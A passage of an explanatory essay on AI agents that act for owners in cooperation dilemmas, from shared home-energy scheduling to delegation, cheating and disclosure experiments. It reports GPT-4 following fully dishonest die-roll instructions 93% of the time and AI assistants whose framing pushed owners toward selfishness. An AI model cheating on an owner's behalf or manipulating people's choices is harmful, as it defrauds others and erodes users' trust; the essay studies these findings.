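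If both homes play tit-for-tat and only one of them starts by moving, they take turns from then on. At the well, an accident caused the same alternation, and it did harm.

Taking turns is worthwhile only for homes that are patient enough. The home whose turn it is to move pays an extra $50 today and saves $250 tomorrow, when the other home moves. If it refuses, the other home stops moving too. Moving is therefore worthwhile when 50 < 250δ, or when the discount factor δ is above 0.2. Perera and colleagues write this condition as p < δ, where the inconvenience cost p is the mover's net loss divided by the extra amount each home pays when the two clash, here 50/250 = 0.2.

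### A reward for taking turns

Even when the condition holds, never moving remains an equilibrium. Perera and colleagues simulated two populations whose members switch towards strategies that do better. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.51, the populations mostly settled on never moving, but more of them took turns when δ was 0.95.

The researchers then gave the agents an extra reward for successful cooperation. An agent receives it only if all three of these conditions hold:

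- The agent has paid a cost of cooperation, meaning that it chose a more expensive schedule than its best reply and so lowered prices for others.
- Its own total cost is below its recent average.
- The population's cost is below its recent average.

The reward is then

Ω × (cost of cooperation) / (agent's total cost)

where Ω is a large number. Suppose the two homes have been clashing every day and then take turns for two days. Each pays $800 over the two days instead of $1,000, and each has once paid $50 more than its best reply would have cost. Each agent's reward is therefore Ω × 50/800. A home that moved on both days while its neighbour never did would pay $1,100 and get no reward.

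An agent can calculate this from total demand and prices, without learning its neighbours' appliances or habits. With the extra reward, the simulated populations took turns even when δ was 0.51. Perera and colleagues put the saving at about 25% when p is 0.5. They count only costs above the $250 that a home would pay if it never clashed, so the saving would be 12.5% of a $500 bill.

### When only one home has the agent

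The first household to install such an agent will have neighbours without one. Perera and colleagues modelled this by giving the extra reward to only one of the two populations. Both had lower costs than if neither had the reward, but at low discount factors the population without it gained more. Agents with the extra reward are more likely to move first, so they bear the inconvenience first and get their benefit later.

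The table shows how large this difference can be in the example. It gives each home's average daily cost, with later days weighted less, assuming the adopter always moves first and the neighbour then takes turns.

| Discount factor | Adopter | Neighbour without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $490 | $310 |
| 0.5 | $450 | $350 |
| 0.9 | $408 | $392 |

Both owners would pay $500 if neither adopted, so the adopter gains in every row. But an owner would rather have the neighbour adopt. With δ at 0.5, an owner without the agent pays $350 if the neighbour has it. If both have it and are equally likely to move first, each can expect to pay $400. Adoption is therefore a game of greed without fear, like Chicken.

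Patient households have little incentive to leave adoption to the neighbour, since doing so saves only $8 a day at a δ of 0.9. Perera and colleagues consider discount factors close to 1 unrealistic in most settings, but a household would have one if it kept the same neighbours and valued tomorrow's savings almost as much as today's.

The adopter's gain depends on having a neighbour that learns to respond. An owner whose agent kept alternating with a neighbour that never moved would pay $525 instead of $500. The study also modelled adoption with only two players at a time. On a street with hundreds of homes, one home's move would barely change the price, so the others would have little reason to respond. Coordination is still valuable in larger groups. With six selfish learners, the highest total cost was more than double the highest under a central schedule. But the researchers tested the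 extra reward on learning agents only in pairs, with one or two appliances each.

### What people tell their agents to do

Owners also affect how cooperative an agent is through their instructions. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation, and experiments on delegation have similarly mixed results. Few such experiments exist. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which let the AI make decisions.

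In the best-known result, from *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), people programmed autonomous vehicles to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves. The researchers had expected the opposite, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Their explanation is that people think less about the immediate selfish reward when they decide in advance. The 1,225 volunteers showed the same tendency in an abstract dilemma without cars.

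Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found a similar pattern in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 120, players kept what they had left. If it did not, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When they chose or configured an agent to play for them, 20 of 23 groups did. With so few groups, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five even if delegating made no difference.

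A group can succeed while some owners do badly. If three agents always contribute 4 and three contribute nothing, the account reaches exactly 120. The contributors' owners end with nothing, and the other owners each keep 40 units. Earnings varied more when agents played, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that such inequality may discourage people from delegating even where delegation would help most. Participants who had configured their own agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from a list.

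Research on cheating is less encouraging. Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the results of die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the results, which the researchers published in 2025:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
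| Reported them themselves | 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train a machine | about half |
| Set a machine's goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

This does not directly contradict the vehicle study, because the cheats took money from the experimenters, not from another player who could have gained from their cooperation. The form of the instruction also mattered. Someone who sets a goal of maximum profit can benefit from a lie without asking for it, while someone who writes rules for each situation has to ask for the lie explicitly. But even explicit rules lowered honesty by about 20 percentage points.

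The setting may also affect how selfish people make their agents. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies of trading and negotiation in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are. A study could test whether bargaining itself prompts tougher instructions by having the same participants program agents for both a shared task and a sale.

Owners have less influence over a decision when they hand it to a program that learns for itself. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning programs with people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs tended to cooperate less than people did, especially when cooperation was risky. An owner who would have cooperated in person could therefore end up with an agent that doesn't.

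### How other people respond

Using an agent can make other people less cooperative towards its owner. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people in which ChatGPT made some players' decisions in five two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other player, and 56% when the other player made their own decisions. Adjusting ChatGPT to the stated preferences of the player it represented did not restore the lost payoffs.

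When people could not tell whether a person or an AI was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person. Owners therefore had a reason to hide their use of AI. They delegated 41% of decisions to AI when they could do so secretly and 38% when the other player would know.

Suspicion of AI can also reduce cooperation among people who don't use it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, told 161 people that they could not use AI in a one-round public goods game. Half learned that no one in their group of four could use AI, and the other half learned that some members might use it. Each person had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total.

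People contributed an average of 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39, or 22% less, when others might. They also felt less close to members who might use AI, and thought that others considered a smaller contribution appropriate. They would have been right to distrust some models. When the researchers asked for advice on the same game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 trials. Gemini 3 Fast did so in 43 and recommended contributing everything in 54.

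The evidence for this drop is modest (p = .042 on a one-sided test), and Dvorak and colleagues found no such effect of uncertainty in a much larger experiment. Suspicion may also matter less once people can see how a group behaves. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) placed three people in a group with a program labelled either "human" or "AI" for ten rounds. The group's behaviour, but not the label, predicted cooperation.

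An agent's own behaviour can also overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with machines. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, GPT-4 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with people. Fair agents, which gave weight to equality but still put their own outcome first, overcame the reluctance, while selfish and altruistic agents did not. An owner's agent therefore doesn't have to be selfless to win cooperation. Selflessness may even be a disadvantage, since Guo, Mu and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* that people exploit a benevolent machine more readily than a benevolent person.

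### Loyalty to the owner and concern for strangers

An agent that cooperates only with partners who reciprocate rarely has to choose between its owner and others, because its restraint usually benefits both. Their interests conflict when an agent makes sacrifices for people who give nothing back. Suppose one home's agent values each dollar on the neighbour's bill at 25 cents on its owner's. Moving costs the owner $50 each day and saves the neighbour $250, which the agent values at $62.50, so it moves every time. If the neighbour never takes a turn, the owner loses $1,500 over 30 days and the neighbour saves $7,500.

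The argument for strict loyalty is that the owner got the agent to act for them and never agreed to give up gains for others. The owner might not notice the loss, just as the weaker agents' owners in Anthropic's market seemed not to notice theirs. The agent also knows little about the people it is helping, who may be richer than its owner. If other agents learn that it gives way to those in need, they can exaggerate their needs. Concern for the other player can also harm third parties, as it does in price collusion.

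But loyalty has limits when people act for each other. An estate agent works for the seller but still shouldn't lie to a buyer about a leaking roof. In the die-roll task, people acting for someone else followed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time, while GPT-4 followed them 93% of the time. Replacing human agents with perfectly loyal programs would therefore make it easier for owners to cheat. This is a strong argument for building honesty into agents, but it doesn't show that an agent should spend its owner's money on strangers.

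A better argument for such spending is that owners themselves may be better off if every agent does some of it. Two homes pay $500 each when their agents consider only today's bill, but would pay $400 each if the agents took turns. Yet each owner may want an exception for their own agent. De Melo points to research in which people wanted other people's autonomous vehicles to save as many lives as possible, but their own to protect the driver. People might therefore vote for considerate agents but buy selfish ones. A standard that applied to all agents would solve this problem, but a developer that made only its own agents considerate would be asking its customers to pay for everyone else's benefit.

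An agent should therefore treat honesty and sacrifice differently. It should refuse to cheat for its owner even if the owner objects, because the owner has no right to what cheating would gain. It should make sacrifices that nobody repays only if the owner has agreed to them or a rule requires the same of everyone. The owner could agree to a monthly limit on these sacrifices, so that the agent would not have to ask each time.

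Public expectations are relevant to where these limits should lie. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) measures such expectations by asking people to rate how socially appropriate each possible division of £10 would be if a language model chose it on someone's behalf. Developers could ask the same question about moving an appliance or giving way in traffic.

### What owners should be told

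Owners can agree to a sacrifice only if they know how much it might cost. The seller of the home-energy agent should tell them that taking turns saves $100 a day on average if the neighbour responds, but that moving costs $50 on any day when the neighbour would not have moved in return. The seller should also say how soon the agent stops moving if the neighbour doesn't respond, and that neighbours without the agent may gain more. Owners would also need to see their actual costs, because the extra reward used in training is not money they receive.

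The choice of instructions should be equally clear. An owner who chooses a setting labelled "maximise profit" should be told whether the agent will mislead people or break promises to achieve it. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tested was a line in the user's instructions that explicitly forbade cheating in the specific task. General appeals to ethics worked less well, and even the specific ban did not always prevent cheating.

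Owners should also know whether an agent is trying to influence them. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants to 1,283 people playing a collective-risk game in small groups. Assistants that used arguments tailored to each player's social attitudes to encourage cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that excused selfishness had a larger and more lasting effect. A developer that lets its agents persuade owners to cooperate could therefore use the same ability, more effectively, to make owners selfish.

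People who deal with an agent also have an interest in knowing that it is one, even though disclosure can reduce their cooperation with it. Saying whom the agent represents may limit that loss. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that participants showed more concern for a machine partner when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. This is unlikely to prevent the whole loss. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was also playing for real people, and their partners still cooperated less.
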